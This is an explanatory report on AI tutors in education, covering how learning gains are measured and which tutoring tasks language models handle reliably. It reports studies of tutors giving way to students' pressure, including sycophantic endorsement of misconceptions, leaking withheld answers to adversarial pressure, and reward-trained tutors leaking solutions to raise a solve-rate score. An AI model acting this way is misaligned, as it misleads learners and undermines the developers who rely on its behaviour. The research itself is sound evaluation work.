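# AI tutoring in schools and universities: what it can do, how to measure learning, and who answers for failures

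## What is an AI tutor, and what would show that it teaches?

An AI tutor is a system built on a large language model (LLM) and set up to teach through hints, questions and feedback. An LLM is a program that has learned to produce text from an enormous body of existing text. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini also run on LLMs, but they have no teaching instructions and answer almost anything a user asks. They may explain algebra very well, but explaining is only part of teaching, and much of the research on AI tutors concerns the difference between the two.

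Teaching by computer is much older than language models. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) recounts that earlier programs such as AutoTutor held conversations with students and worked well, but people had to write all the subject knowledge and feedback rules by hand. Language models removed most of that work. A developer can now create a fluent tutor with a single set of instructions, and Khanmigo, which the nonprofit Khan Academy introduced in 2023, reaches millions of students.

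Many students now learn with AI, though mostly not with AI tutors. According to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results*, which report on an international test of 15-year-olds, 46% of students in OECD countries use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. The best evidence on which tools students use comes from the United States. In Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 1,017 teenagers from April and May 2026, 68% of those who used AI for schoolwork used general-purpose tools, and 14% used tutors such as Khanmigo.

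### One mistake, two replies

Suppose a student solving 2(x + 3) = 14 writes 2x + 3 = 14, then 2x = 11, then x = 5.5. The student multiplied the x by 2 but not the 3, and the right answer is 4. The student types these steps into a chat window and asks what went wrong.

A general-purpose chatbot will usually reply that the 2 multiplies everything inside the bracket, so the second line should be 2x + 6 = 14. It will then work out that 2x = 8 and x = 4. This explanation is correct and clear, and the student can copy it down and go on to the next question.

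An AI tutor might ask the student to put 5.5 back into the original equation and work out the left side. It comes to 17, not 14, so the student knows something is wrong but still has to find the mistake. If that doesn't help, the tutor can ask what the 2 in front of the bracket applies to. If the student is still stuck, it can suggest working out 2(1 + 3) with and without the bracket, which gives 8 with it and 5 without.

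*The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026), which reviews research on human tutoring, reports that expert tutors often give indirect cues that prompt students to correct their own mistakes, and that these cues tend to improve learning more than other forms of feedback do. A reply that looks less helpful may therefore be better for learning, but it takes the student more time and effort.

Both replies are defaults that a determined student can get around, by asking a general-purpose chatbot for hints only or by pressing an AI tutor until it gives the answer. The defaults still matter because most students will accept whatever reply they get. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) argues that researchers need to know what help students get from an ordinary chatbot before they can tell whether a specialized tutor changes anything.

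### How developers build an AI tutor

The easiest method is to write instructions, which the developer places before the conversation and the student normally doesn't see. One set in *KnowSim* (2026) includes the line "Do not give the complete answer in your first response." Another bans questions that the student could answer by looking up a fact, to make the student reason. The instructions in *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026), for a beginners' programming course, tell the model to ask one question at a time, wait for the answer, and offer a counterexample when the answer is wrong.

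Models can follow such instructions quite strictly. In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026), researchers told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to help students with mathematical proofs by asking questions and giving partial hints, but not direct answers. Two people independently checked 80 randomly chosen sessions and found that the model had withheld the answer in every one. Some students still kept pushing for solutions. These findings don't show what the students did with the hints.

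Developers can also give the tutor course materials. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the course's own texts for passages relevant to the student's question and gives the model both the passages and the question. *Comparing the Impact of Pedagogy-Informed Custom and General-Purpose GAI Chatbots* (2026) tested a science tutor built this way, with instructions to question students step by step. The general-purpose chatbot used for comparison had an identical interface, so the look of the screen could not cause a difference in results.

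The most expensive method is to train the model itself on examples of teaching, as Google did with LearnLM. Training can go wrong in ways that instructions do not. Adak and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on dialogues between students and tutors made models worse at facts and reasoning. They also describe work with simulated students in which developers rewarded a tutor for how often the student solved the problem immediately. The tutor became more likely to give solutions away, a failure known as answer leakage. When the developers enforced good teaching more strictly, the simulated students finished fewer problems in the short run, which is a difficulty for companies that sell tutors on the basis of completed homework.

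### What counts as learning

The student in the bracket example may get ten equations out of ten right with a chatbot open. That score measures *assisted performance*, which is how well a student does on a task while AI help is available. An *unassisted test* is taken without AI and shows what the student can do alone. The *learning gain* is the improvement in unassisted test results that a lesson or tool causes.

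Transfer and retention are stricter measures of learning than an unassisted test. *Transfer* means using what one has learned on kinds of problems one has not practised. For example, a student who has only practised equations like 2(x + 3) = 14 might be given a word problem about two identical shopping baskets and have to recognise that the equation should include a bracket. *Retention* means still being able to do something weeks or months after learning it. A student can do well on an unassisted test soon after a lesson but show neither transfer nor retention by the end of term.

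By definition, a learning gain must be caused by the tutor, and this is hard to show. Scores rise over a term anyway because teachers are teaching too. Comparing students who use AI with students who don't is not enough either. The OECD found that students who use AI for specific schoolwork tasks, such as summarising texts or drafting, score about 20 points lower in science than students who do not. AI use might lower scores, weaker students might use AI more often, or both, and a survey cannot separate these explanations.

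A *randomised trial* can show whether an AI tutor teaches. Researchers assign the tool to students at random, so the groups with and without it are alike on average in ability, motivation, home background and other traits, measured or not. If the groups are large enough and the one with the tool does better afterwards, the tool is the likely reason.

What such a trial shows depends on the comparison group and on take-up, the share of students offered a tool who use it. An AI tutor might do better than a textbook but worse than a good teacher, or better than no help at all but only as well as a general-purpose chatbot, so "the tutor works" means little without knowing what the other students did. A trial that compares everyone offered the tool with everyone else measures the effect of the offer. If most students never open the tool, that effect may be close to zero even if the tool helps the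 few who use it.

### Reading an effect size

Tests have different numbers of marks, so researchers report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. The Texas Center for Learning Disabilities' *Interpreting Statistical Effects of Educational Interventions* (2013) defines the standardised effect size as the difference between the average of the group that got the treatment and the average of the comparison group, in SD units:

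effect = (average with the tool − average without it) / SD

On a test with a standard deviation (SD) of 20 marks, an effect of +0.15 SD is a gain of 3 marks, and an effect of −0.37 SD is a loss of 7.4 marks.

An effect size is often easier to understand as a change in rank. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of +0.15 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile of the comparison group, ahead of half the group, to about the 56th. An effect of −0.37 SD moves the same student down to about the 36th. These are averages, and some students will gain or lose much more than others.

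Even effects measured in SDs are not neatly comparable from one test to another. The Center for Global Development's *A Standard Deviation of What?* compares two reading programmes of similar cost, one in Nigeria with an effect of 0.42 SD and one in Colombia with an effect of 0.17 SD. But the Nigerian children had learned to sound out 1.5 more letters and read a third of a word more per minute, while the Colombian children read eight more letters and five more words per minute. An effect in SDs is the gain divided by the spread of scores, so a tiny gain can look large when nearly all children score close together.

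"Months of learning", which newspapers and school leaders prefer, is an even looser measure. Analysts calculate it by dividing the effect by the amount students typically gain in a year, which depends on age, subject and test. The +0.15 SD effect equals a little over three months of learning if students typically gain 0.4 SD in a nine-month school year, but a year and a half if they gain 0.1 SD, as older students might. The OECD equates 20 PISA points with about one year of schooling. The SD on that scale is roughly 100 points, so the effect would equal about three quarters of a year.

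Converting an effect into years of learning means dividing it by typical growth, which gives nonsense when that growth is close to zero. *Research Rigor Is Undermined by Translating Into Years of Learning* (Pane and Baird, 2019) points to a result of 276 years of learning and calls for an end to the practice. NWEA's *Guidelines for selecting benchmarks to calculate months of learning* adds that analysts choose the growth benchmark themselves, and can choose one that makes a small effect look substantial. The SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, a Stanford brief from August 2026, credits intensive human tutoring with gains of "three to more than 15 months". Readers cannot compare that range with an AI tutor's effect in SD without knowing which benchmark produced it.

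### How far the evidence reaches

Most research on AI tutors does not measure learning. Adak and colleagues classified 88 studies of tutoring with language models, from 2022 through August 2026, into five levels by the strongest conclusion about learners that each could support.

| Level | What the study provides evidence about | Studies that stop at this level | Studies that reach this level or higher |
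|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Single responses or components of the system | 12 | 88 |
| E2 | Teaching quality, as judged by people or by another model | 49 | 76 |
| E3 | What happens next in the task or the conversation | 17 | 27 |
| E4 | Learning gains in real students | 9 | 10 |
| E5 | Transfer or delayed retention | 1 | 1 |

Of the 88 studies, 10 measured human learning, and one, a 2026 experiment with mathematics practice by Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues, reached the top level. The largest group, 49 studies, went no further than judging teaching quality. In the algebra example, a study at that level would have experts rate the tutor's hint about putting 5.5 back into the equation. They may well rate it highly, but finding out whether the student could then solve the next equation alone would require testing the student.

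Adak and colleagues stress that the ladder ranks the claim a study can support, not how well the study was run, so a careful study at E2 can be better work than a sloppy one at E4. The 78 studies below E4 are not failures either, since many of them set out to build a better simulated student or scoring method and never claimed to show learning. Of the 34 studies that report some consequence for the learner or the task, 10 measured learning. That share is less bleak, though still only one study reached the top level.

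A study reaches E4 by measuring learning, whether or not it finds any. Ruffle&Riley, a tutor in which two AI characters talk through a lesson, is among the ten, although its students showed no significant short-term advantage over students who simply read. The 88 studies are a structured sample gathered from journals, conferences and citation trails, so the percentages do not describe all published work. Most of the work is in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to mark right or wrong.

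The same audit looked at whether tutors adapt to the student. In 20 of the 88 studies, the system explicitly estimated what the student knew, misunderstood, wanted or felt, and in 14 of those 20 the tutor used the estimate to choose its next action. Only 9 of the 88 studies combined such an estimate, an action that depended on it, an explicit teaching strategy and a measured consequence. Even when a tutor uses an estimate, the effect can be small. Adak and colleagues cite a benchmark by Conrad Borchers and Tianze Shou in which language models responded only weakly to students' errors at points where the teaching should have changed.

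### Three ways to fail

An AI tutor can fail the student with the bracket by saying something false, such as confirming that x = 5.5. It might also reject a correct method because it expected another one. For instance, the student might divide both sides by 2 first, get x + 3 = 7, and be told to start again. A teacher or an answer key can catch such errors, but the student often can't, because spotting them reliably takes the skill the tutor is meant to teach.

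A tutor can also give correct answers but do the student's thinking. The chatbot in the example does this, as does a tutor that starts with a hint but gives the solution as soon as the student types "I don't get it". Adak and colleagues note that a response that is harmless as assistance can be harmful as teaching if it creates dependence or lets the student skip the reasoning. This failure shows up when the student takes a test without assistance. An accuracy check will not find it, and assisted performance may even rise because of it.

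The tutor can also misjudge what the student knows. The student may understand brackets but drop the 6 out of haste, and the tutor responds with a long lesson on a rule the student learned last year. Or the student may find x = 4 by trying numbers, and the tutor treats the correct answer as mastery and moves on to harder equations. In both cases, everything the tutor says may be true, and it may not give away any answers. To notice the error, a teacher needs to compare the tutor's estimate with evidence from outside the conversation, such as a few questions the student answers alone.

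## Which tutoring tasks can a language model do reliably?

When a student solving an equation wrongly writes 2x + 3 = 14, a tutor has to solve the equation, notice the error, work out why the student made it, and choose a hint that leaves the student some of the work. If the student insists the line is right, the tutor has to keep correcting it. If the student turns out to be in serious trouble, the tutor has to alert an adult. Models are much better at some of these tasks than at others, so a school can learn very little from a single score for "tutoring ability".

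Few tests of these tasks involve a student who is trying to learn something. Researchers mostly use transcripts of past lessons or have a second language model play the student. Simulated students are cheap and can be used in thousands of lessons, but Adak and colleagues cite comparisons that found they make different errors from real learners and learn differently.

### Solving and explaining a problem

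A model succeeds at this task if its answer is right and its explanation contains no false steps. The usual test checks only the answer, which a program can compare with a key. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) includes one such test among its seven for mathematics tutors. GPT-4o solved 90% of the word problems, and LearnLM-1.5-Pro, a version of Google's teaching model, solved 94%. Even then, Macina and colleagues called this kind of test saturated and contaminated, meaning that models score near the top and the problems were probably in their training data. Leading models have improved a great deal since, and they now rarely get a school algebra problem wrong.

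Writing a new problem with a correct answer key is harder, and tutors do it often. In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), 13 AI tutors taught real students for the GRE, an American admission test for graduate school. The models wrote their own practice questions, and students could dispute the answers. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, drew the most disputes, on about 11% of the quantitative questions that students answered. Some of those students were surely wrong, but the models whose practice questions expert tutors preferred also tended to draw fewer disputes, which suggests that a fair number of the complaints were justified.

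False explanations are rarer than they used to be. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested models on thousands of student messages in mathematics, physics and chemistry, written to provoke bad tutoring. GPT-5-mini gave fabricated, misleading or one-sided information in 4% to 12% of single replies to the messages aimed at that failure, depending on the subject, and in 6% or fewer of longer conversations. Most of the other models tested dated from 2023 and 2024, and some of them failed on more than 80% of the single messages.

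### Judging whether the student's work is right

When checking a student's solution, a tutor must accept correct work, reject wrong work, and ideally point to the first line that went wrong. Being able to solve the problem helps less than one might expect. Macina and colleagues gave models 2,004 written solutions, half of them with a mistake. They scored the verdicts with F1, which combines the share of flagged solutions that were wrong with the share of wrong solutions that were flagged. GPT-4o scored 0.67, the same score a tutor would get by marking every solution wrong, and LearnLM scored 0.75. GPT-4o found the first mistaken step 37% of the time and LearnLM 57%.

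Weaker models seem to err more often by rejecting correct work than by accepting wrong work, and seeing more of the conversation can make this worse. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models, the kind a school could run on its own machines, on 2,262 tutoring exchanges in which three quarters of the student answers were correct. The models recognised 44% of the correct answers when they saw only the student's last message, but 20% when they saw the whole conversation. No model was right more than 63% of the time, though one that approved every answer would have been right 75% of the time.

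The same models seemed to improve with more context on two other datasets, but those datasets contained only wrong answers, so a model could score higher just by marking more answers wrong. Many tests of tutors also start from a student's mistake, so a tutor that disagreed with every student would pass them.

Both sets of scores come from models well behind the best available. A leading model of late 2026 can solve all these problems, and it should easily be able to check a student's steps against a solution it already has. But this is an inference from its ability to solve problems, and such inferences have failed before, as GPT-4o's results show. A school that wants assurance should include plenty of correct student work in its trial, some of it using unusual methods.

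### Finding the misconception behind an error

A tutor has to find the cause of an error as well as the error itself, because a student who dropped the 6 out of haste needs different help from one who misunderstands brackets. Human teachers vary in this skill, and it seems to matter. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) cites research by Chen and colleagues in which teachers who could predict their students' most common wrong answers had students who improved more.

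*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can identify why a student went wrong or got stuck. It used 100 such moments from online mathematics lessons taught by human tutors between November 2024 and July 2025. Two researchers labelled each moment with one of five causes: the student was unsure, used numbers from another problem, chose the wrong operation, held a wrong idea, or made a slip in the working. They used a sixth label when the transcript didn't contain enough to tell. Three current models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5, then labelled the same moments using a detailed codebook and 17 worked examples.

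Cohn and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The models' agreement with the researchers' final labels ranged from 0.52 to 0.60. A stronger Google model set to maximum reasoning effort reached 0.59, so extra reasoning did not close the gap with the researchers. The models agreed with each other much more, at 0.76 to 0.78. They tended to make the same mistakes, particularly diagnosing a misconception where the researchers saw another cause or no clear cause. If a developer had three models vote on a diagnosis, the models would therefore often agree on a wrong one.

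The models probably do this less well than a trained person, although they look about as good when compared with the two researchers. The researchers' agreement score was only 0.59 before they discussed their 29 disputed cases. That comparison favours the models because the final labels came from the researchers' own judgements, including the 71 on which they agreed from the start, so each researcher's first labels would match the final labels better than they matched the other's. Still, if two people who know the codebook well disagree on 29 cases in 100, the transcript alone often does not settle the question, and a good tutor would ask the student another question before deciding.

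Lee and colleagues tested small models on a different task, picking the right algebra misconception from a list of 55. The best model was right only 54.5% of the time, though that is far above chance. Diagnosis and marking were also separate skills, since the model that was best at spotting errors in the mixed set was the worst at naming them.

A correct diagnosis is useful only if it changes the help a tutor gives. Lee and colleagues gave the tutors the student's true misconception, and then a deliberately wrong one. The simulated students did about equally well afterwards in both cases, so the tutors apparently made little use of the information.

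Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, found much the same using an earlier generation of models and data from real children. The data came from Lynnette, an older kind of tutoring program that uses fixed rules to check each step of an equation. They had models suggest what a parent should say in 75 short episodes in which the parent helped a child work through equations. Then they removed one piece of information at a time, such as the child's wrong steps or the program's own hint, and measured whether the suggestions changed more than they would by chance.

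Across three models and five kinds of information, only one of the fifteen comparisons showed a significant change. Llama 3 70B's messages changed when the child's wrong steps were removed, while GPT-4o's did not change significantly for any of the five. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in fifteen comparisons. But the test may be too harsh, because removing one item leaves the other four in place, and a model could often guess the child's error from the suggested next step. The measure also compares the overall meaning of messages, so it could miss a hint that changed in one important word.

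In subjects where people have written the rules, a practical approach is to use rule-based software like Lynnette to mark students' steps and track their skills, and a language model for the conversation. This won't help in history or literature, where nobody has written such rules.

### Why a good solver can be a poor teacher

Macina and colleagues also tested how well models reply to a student who has made a mistake. They trained a judge model to prefer guiding questions and hints over solutions, and measured how often it preferred a model's reply to a human teacher's. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 88% of the word problems, but the judge preferred its replies only 6% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B solved 60% of the problems, and the judge preferred its replies 64% of the time. LearnLM did well on both measures, so one model can have both skills, but a model that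 solves problems well does not necessarily teach well.

One reason is what developers train models to do. Ordinary training rewards a complete, correct answer, and a tutor often has to hold exactly that back. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, ran the reward experiment mentioned earlier, training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simulated lessons. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program gives the model a score after each attempt and adjusts it to score higher. After each lesson, the simulated student tried the problem several times, and judge models decided whether the tutoring had been sound. The score was:

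reward = solve rate + (verdict − 1) × λ

The solve rate is the share of the student's attempts that were right. The verdict is 1 if all the judges accept the lesson and 0 if any rejects it. The number λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty for bad teaching.

Suppose one tutor gives the answer away, and the student then answers correctly nine times in ten, but the judges reject the lesson. Another tutor gives hints, the student answers correctly six times in ten, and the judges accept the lesson. If λ, the penalty for rejection, is 0, the rewards are 0.9 and 0.6, so training pushes the model towards giving answers away. If λ is 1.5, the rewards are −0.6 and 0.6, so training pushes it towards giving hints.

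| Tutor | Rise in the student's solve rate after the lesson (percentage points) | Lessons in which the tutor leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before this training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash, for comparison | 4.3 | 0.9% |

The tutor with no penalty scores best in the middle column but is plainly the worst teacher. The test reused the problem from the lesson, so a student who had heard the answer could repeat it. A test on a new problem might well have reversed the ranking, but this experiment did not include one. Simulated students may also exaggerate the effect, since a model that has just read an answer will reliably copy it.

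The tutor leaked more often with the penalty λ at 1.0 (18.4%) than at 0.75 (10.6%), so a larger penalty did not always reduce leaking. It still leaked far less with every penalty tested than with none.

### Choosing a hint and withholding the answer

A good hint leaves the student with something to do and enough help to do it. Researchers can count leaked answers much more easily than they can recognise good hints, so most results are about leaks. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which ChatGPT gave away the solution in 66% of tutoring conversations. Instructing the model not to give away the answer has since worked fairly well with cooperative students, as it did for GPT-4o in the study of mathematical proofs.

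Tutoring a student who wants the answer is a different task. Zhao and colleagues had a model play a student and press the tutors for solutions to 240 word problems, using six kinds of pressure. These included blunt demands, emotional appeals, deliberately wrong guesses, and invented justifications, such as a statistic about how withholding answers harms students. The tutors had the correct solutions and instructions not to reveal them.

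The tutors built on small and medium-sized open models leaked the answer in 40% to 75% of conversations that used hand-written messages. Invented justifications worked best, at 74% on average, and emotional appeals worst, at 47%. The leaks usually came after several rounds of pressure, so a short trial by a teacher could easily miss them.

One of the tutors that gave away answers most often was trained with the method of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues. It revealed the answer in 75% of these conversations, as often as the model it was built from, although it took longer to do so. It had learned to withhold answers from simulated students who cooperated, but it often stopped withholding them when students pushed.

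Fairly simple defences helped a great deal. One makes the tutor write a private plan for helping the student before it replies. Another has a second model check each reply for the answer and a third model rewrite the reply if necessary. Against the most effective attacker, a model that Zhao and colleagues had trained for the purpose, the private plan cut leaks from 70% to 3% in a tutor built on Qwen2.5-32B. A tutor built on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B still leaked the answer in 38% of conversations, down from 82%. In programming tasks, the private plan cut leaks only from 88% to 41%.

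GPT-5 resisted much better than the open models without any of these defences, though some of its hints gave away the answer. A strong current model with clear instructions will therefore probably withhold answers in most cases, but a student can still open an ordinary chatbot in another tab.

The quality of the hints is harder to establish. Northcutt and colleagues checked 1,971 AI sessions and 135 sessions with human tutors for six teaching moves, such as asking the student to explain or letting the student try a problem before showing a solution. Models from the same company behaved alike, and Anthropic's scored well. But a session got full credit for using a move once, which favours talkative tutors, and a well-timed question counted the same as a pointless one.

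Researchers can also disagree about a more basic question, whether a hint worked at all. Lee and colleagues had their simulated student try a new problem after each lesson. When they counted only answers in exactly the expected form, 42% of lessons succeeded. When a language model graded the replies and credited evidence of understanding, 81% of the same lessons succeeded. Three other judge models came within a few points of that figure, and human readers largely agreed with the judges. The higher number is therefore probably closer to the truth, but anyone comparing two tutors' success rates needs to know how each developer counted.

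### Agreeing with a student's mistake

An AI tutor that can solve a problem can still abandon the right answer when a student disagrees. This behavior, called sycophancy, was a severe problem in some older models. In tests by Macina and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B solved 91% of word problems, but only 19% when the conversation already contained a student's wrong answer. GPT-4o solved 84% with the wrong answer present.

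A year later, the effect was smaller in the better models. *Check My Work?* (2025) simulated students asking about exam questions and found that GPT-4.1 switched to the answer the user suggested on 6% of questions. More capable models tended to switch less often.

In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) tested whether language models give way when a student defends a misconception. They collected 360 common misconceptions in six subjects and scripted short conversations in which the student states the misconception, the tutor replies, and the student pushes back. The student might cite impressive but irrelevant theory, such as relativity to defend a mistake in basic mechanics, appeal to class notes, or beg the tutor not to call the idea wrong. Both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed or seriously blurred the misconception in about 14% of their replies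 to this pressure.

GPT-5.2 gave way most often to pleas for reassurance (18%) and class notes (17%), and less often to irrelevant theory (8%). Claude gave way most often to irrelevant theory (18%) and least often to pleas for reassurance (9%), so a school that tested only one kind of pressure could easily pick the wrong tutor.

The 14% is probably too low. Two models judged the replies, and the researchers settled the cases where the judges disagreed. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and found sycophancy in 10. If that sample is typical, the true rate is nearer 23%, though 98 cases give only a rough estimate. One judge was GPT-5.2, and it passed all 322 GPT-5.2 replies that the final labels counted as failures.

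Some of this softness can reasonably be defended as good teaching. A harsh correction can put a student off, and a tutor should follow the class's notation even when the textbook uses another. Kasneci and Kasneci accept this, and count a reply as a failure only if it leaves the misconception uncorrected. A more serious limit is that all the scripted students were wrong. A tutor that never changed its answer would get a perfect score, even if it also dismissed students who had found real mistakes in its working. To judge a model as a tutor, one would want to know how often it gives in to students who are wrong and how often to students who are right.

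### Giving feedback on writing and code

Good feedback on a draft or a program is accurate, picks out what matters most, and tells the student what to do next without doing it for them. Researchers usually have experts score comments on qualities like these. Early results were mixed. In a 2023 test, half of GPT-3.5's explanations of bugs in beginners' programs contained at least one false statement. In a comparison using 200 school essays, 16 educators, most of them very experienced, gave somewhat better feedback than GPT-3.5 on every measure except tying comments to the marking criteria.

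Later models do better. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, with nine teaching assistants. The model and the assistants commented on 90 student answers, each explaining in plain English what a piece of code does. Three researchers scored the comments on whether they credited what was right, found a flaw, gave usable guidance, avoided giving away the answer and had a friendly tone. The model's comments scored higher on average than the assistants', although one of the assistants often wrote the best comment. The average may be the more relevant comparison for a large course, since most students get an average assistant.

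Chen and colleagues also had a language model score the comments, and it rated its own feedback higher than the human experts did. This casts doubt on some high scores from earlier studies. In one of them, GPT-4's feedback met all the criteria in 99% of cases, but GPT-4 was also the judge.

Experts rating a comment can't tell whether the student will use it. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) proposes checking the student's next submission in programming courses to see whether they acted on the feedback and whether the change was correct. The few randomised trials with real students suggest that they do use feedback, but that it tends to help only with the task in hand. Chen and colleagues describe a trial with 459 tenth-graders learning English, in which comments from GPT-3.5 improved the revision of an essay by 0.19 SD compared with no feedback. On a new essay the difference was 0.13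 SD, which was not statistically significant. In another trial, 257 programming students did better while they had GPT-4's explanations of error messages, but almost all the advantage disappeared when the explanations stopped.

Language models can write feedback at least as good as a typical teaching assistant's on short, well-defined work. There is less evidence that they can do this for long essays, where the main problem may be the argument as a whole.

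### Holding a plan over a long conversation

Over a whole lesson, a good tutor remembers what the student found hard, returns to it, and doesn't slide into doing the work. The simplest test of whether a model can keep this up is to compare its replies early and late in a conversation. Macina and colleagues found that GPT-4o, with detailed teaching instructions, beat the human teacher's reply 82% of the time in short exchanges and 70% in longer ones. LearnLM barely changed, at 68% and 67%, so training a model for teaching seems to help it keep teaching well as a conversation gets longer.

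Hazra and colleagues reported a more alarming decline, with the failure rate rising from 17.7% in single replies to 77.8% in conversations of five to eight turns. People often quote these figures out of context. They cover only one of the study's eleven categories, in which the tutor encourages dependence, emotional attachment or too much trust in its authority. The average failure rate across all categories rose by only 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the subject, and inaccurate or misleading content was much rarer in conversations than in single replies.

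Hazra and colleagues did not simply extend the single messages into conversations, but wrote the conversations so that the simulated student would escalate step by step towards bad behaviour. The rise in failures therefore mixes the effect of length with the effect of a student trying harder. GPT-5-mini, a newer model, showed the same rise, failing in this category in 9% to 22% of single replies and in around 90% of conversations. Three language models judged the responses, and they agreed fairly well with human readers on a sample (kappa = 0.76).

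The best evidence that current models can teach a whole lesson comes from Northcutt and colleagues. Each model was given the mistakes a student had made on a practice GRE test, planned an hour-long lesson, wrote the exercises and taught the lesson by text chat. The students' scores rose more than those of students who had no tutoring, so the plans were at least workable. In a separate comparison, 51 expert tutors judged pairs of AI-written plans and most often preferred those from Anthropic's larger models. The tutors saw no human-written plans, so the comparison doesn't show how the models compare with human planners.

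Tutoring over a term requires more than tutoring for an hour, because the tutor has to decide what to teach next month and remember what a student forgot. Developers may get better results by giving some of that work to other software, as Chung and colleagues did when they paired a language model with a separate algorithm that chose each next problem.

### Noticing distress and passing it to an adult

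For this task to succeed, the tutor must recognise that a student may be at risk, without raising so many false alarms that staff stop reading its alerts. A responsible adult must then receive the alert and act on it. A benchmark conversation can test only the recognition. The adult's response depends on who receives the alert, at what hour, and what the school has told them to do.

Among the tutoring benchmarks, *TutorCaseBench* (2026) comes closest to testing whether a model can spot a child in danger. It covers students with challenging behaviour, and sensibly takes its criteria from what teachers did in documented cases, because the right response depends so much on the situation. But handling disruptive behaviour in a lesson is not the same as spotting a child in danger.

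Training a tutor to resist emotional pressure for answers could also train it to ignore distress. One of the attacks Zhao and colleagues used to test for answer leakage was a student writing, "I'm losing my mind over this." The tutor did well if it withheld the answer, but a real student might type the same words and mean them. A leakage score would register only the improvement in withholding answers, so the same conversations should also be used to test whether the tutor notices distress.

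### Languages other than English

Most of these results come from English-language material, including the word problems, the GRE sessions, the lesson transcripts from British and American schools, and the scripted arguments about misconceptions. A student who asks for help in Polish or Urdu may get a weaker explanation, a worse diagnosis, or hints in vocabulary too difficult for their age, and English scores can't rule this out. Adak and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not apply to multilingual teaching.

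A language tutor also has to control how difficult its own sentences are. Adak and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Spanish tutoring in which models started at the requested level of difficulty but drifted away from it as the conversation went on. A beginner could find such a tutor increasingly hard to follow. Repeating the requested level at intervals might help, but a school would have to test this with its own students and the languages it teaches.

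### How the tasks sort

Taking recent models where there are results for them, the tasks fall roughly into these groups.

| Task | How reliable | What the verdict depends on | Who the students were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving and explaining a school problem | Reliable | A leading model; someone should check answer keys that smaller models write | Mostly test questions; real students in the work of Northcutt and colleagues |
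| Feedback on short answers and code | Reliable under conditions | A strong model and clear criteria | Real students' work |
| Withholding the answer | Reliable under conditions | A strong model with instructions, or a check on each reply | Mostly simulated |
| Telling a student that a claim is wrong | Reliable under conditions | No pressure from the student; at least one reply in seven failed under pressure | Scripted |
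| Planning and teaching a one-hour lesson | Reliable under conditions | A leading model and a well-defined exam | Real |
| Recognising correct work, especially by an unusual method | Unproven | Small and older models rejected much of it | Mixed, partly simulated |
| Finding the misconception and adapting the help to it | Unproven | Current models reached only moderate agreement with experts | Real lesson transcripts, and simulated students |
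| Keeping to a plan over weeks | Unproven | Most tests last an hour or less | Few real students |
| Noticing distress and passing it to an adult | Unproven | The school's own procedures matter as much as the model | None in these tests |
| Tutoring in languages other than English | Unproven | The particular language, age group and task | Few |

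## Do students learn less when AI gives them the answers?

Strong models can usually withhold an answer if someone instructs them to, but most students use general-purpose chatbots, which give the answer. This may do no harm, since reading worked solutions is a respectable way to study and many textbooks print the answers at the back. Testing students without AI would show whether they learn less this way.

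### A trial in Turkish classrooms

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students from about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic at the board, the students practised on a set of problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam without help. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The practice and the exam both counted towards the students' grades, and independent graders marked them.

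Only the practice period differed between groups. Control classes used their notes and textbooks. Other classes got laptops with either GPT Base, a plain chat window much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, the same window with safeguards. The researchers assigned whole classes to groups, which were comparable because the school places its ordinary students in classes at random.

| Group | Practice score, with help (out of 100) | Exam score, without help (out of 100) |
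|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 64 | 32 |

People usually quote these scores as percentages. Practice scores were 48% higher than the control group's with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor, but the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group on the exam. The exam was hard and the average score low, so 17% is about 5 marks out of 100, or 0.2 standard deviations. The margin of error is a loss of 1 to 10 marks. The GPT Tutor group scored almost the same as the control group on the exam, with a margin of error of 2 or 3 marks either way.

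Students didn't notice these effects. Those with GPT Base did not think they had done worse or learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better than they would have without it.

Students took the exam right after the practice, so the trial measured neither retention nor transfer. It also covered only one school and one subject, and used a model that is now several generations old.

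### How the safeguards worked, and what students asked for

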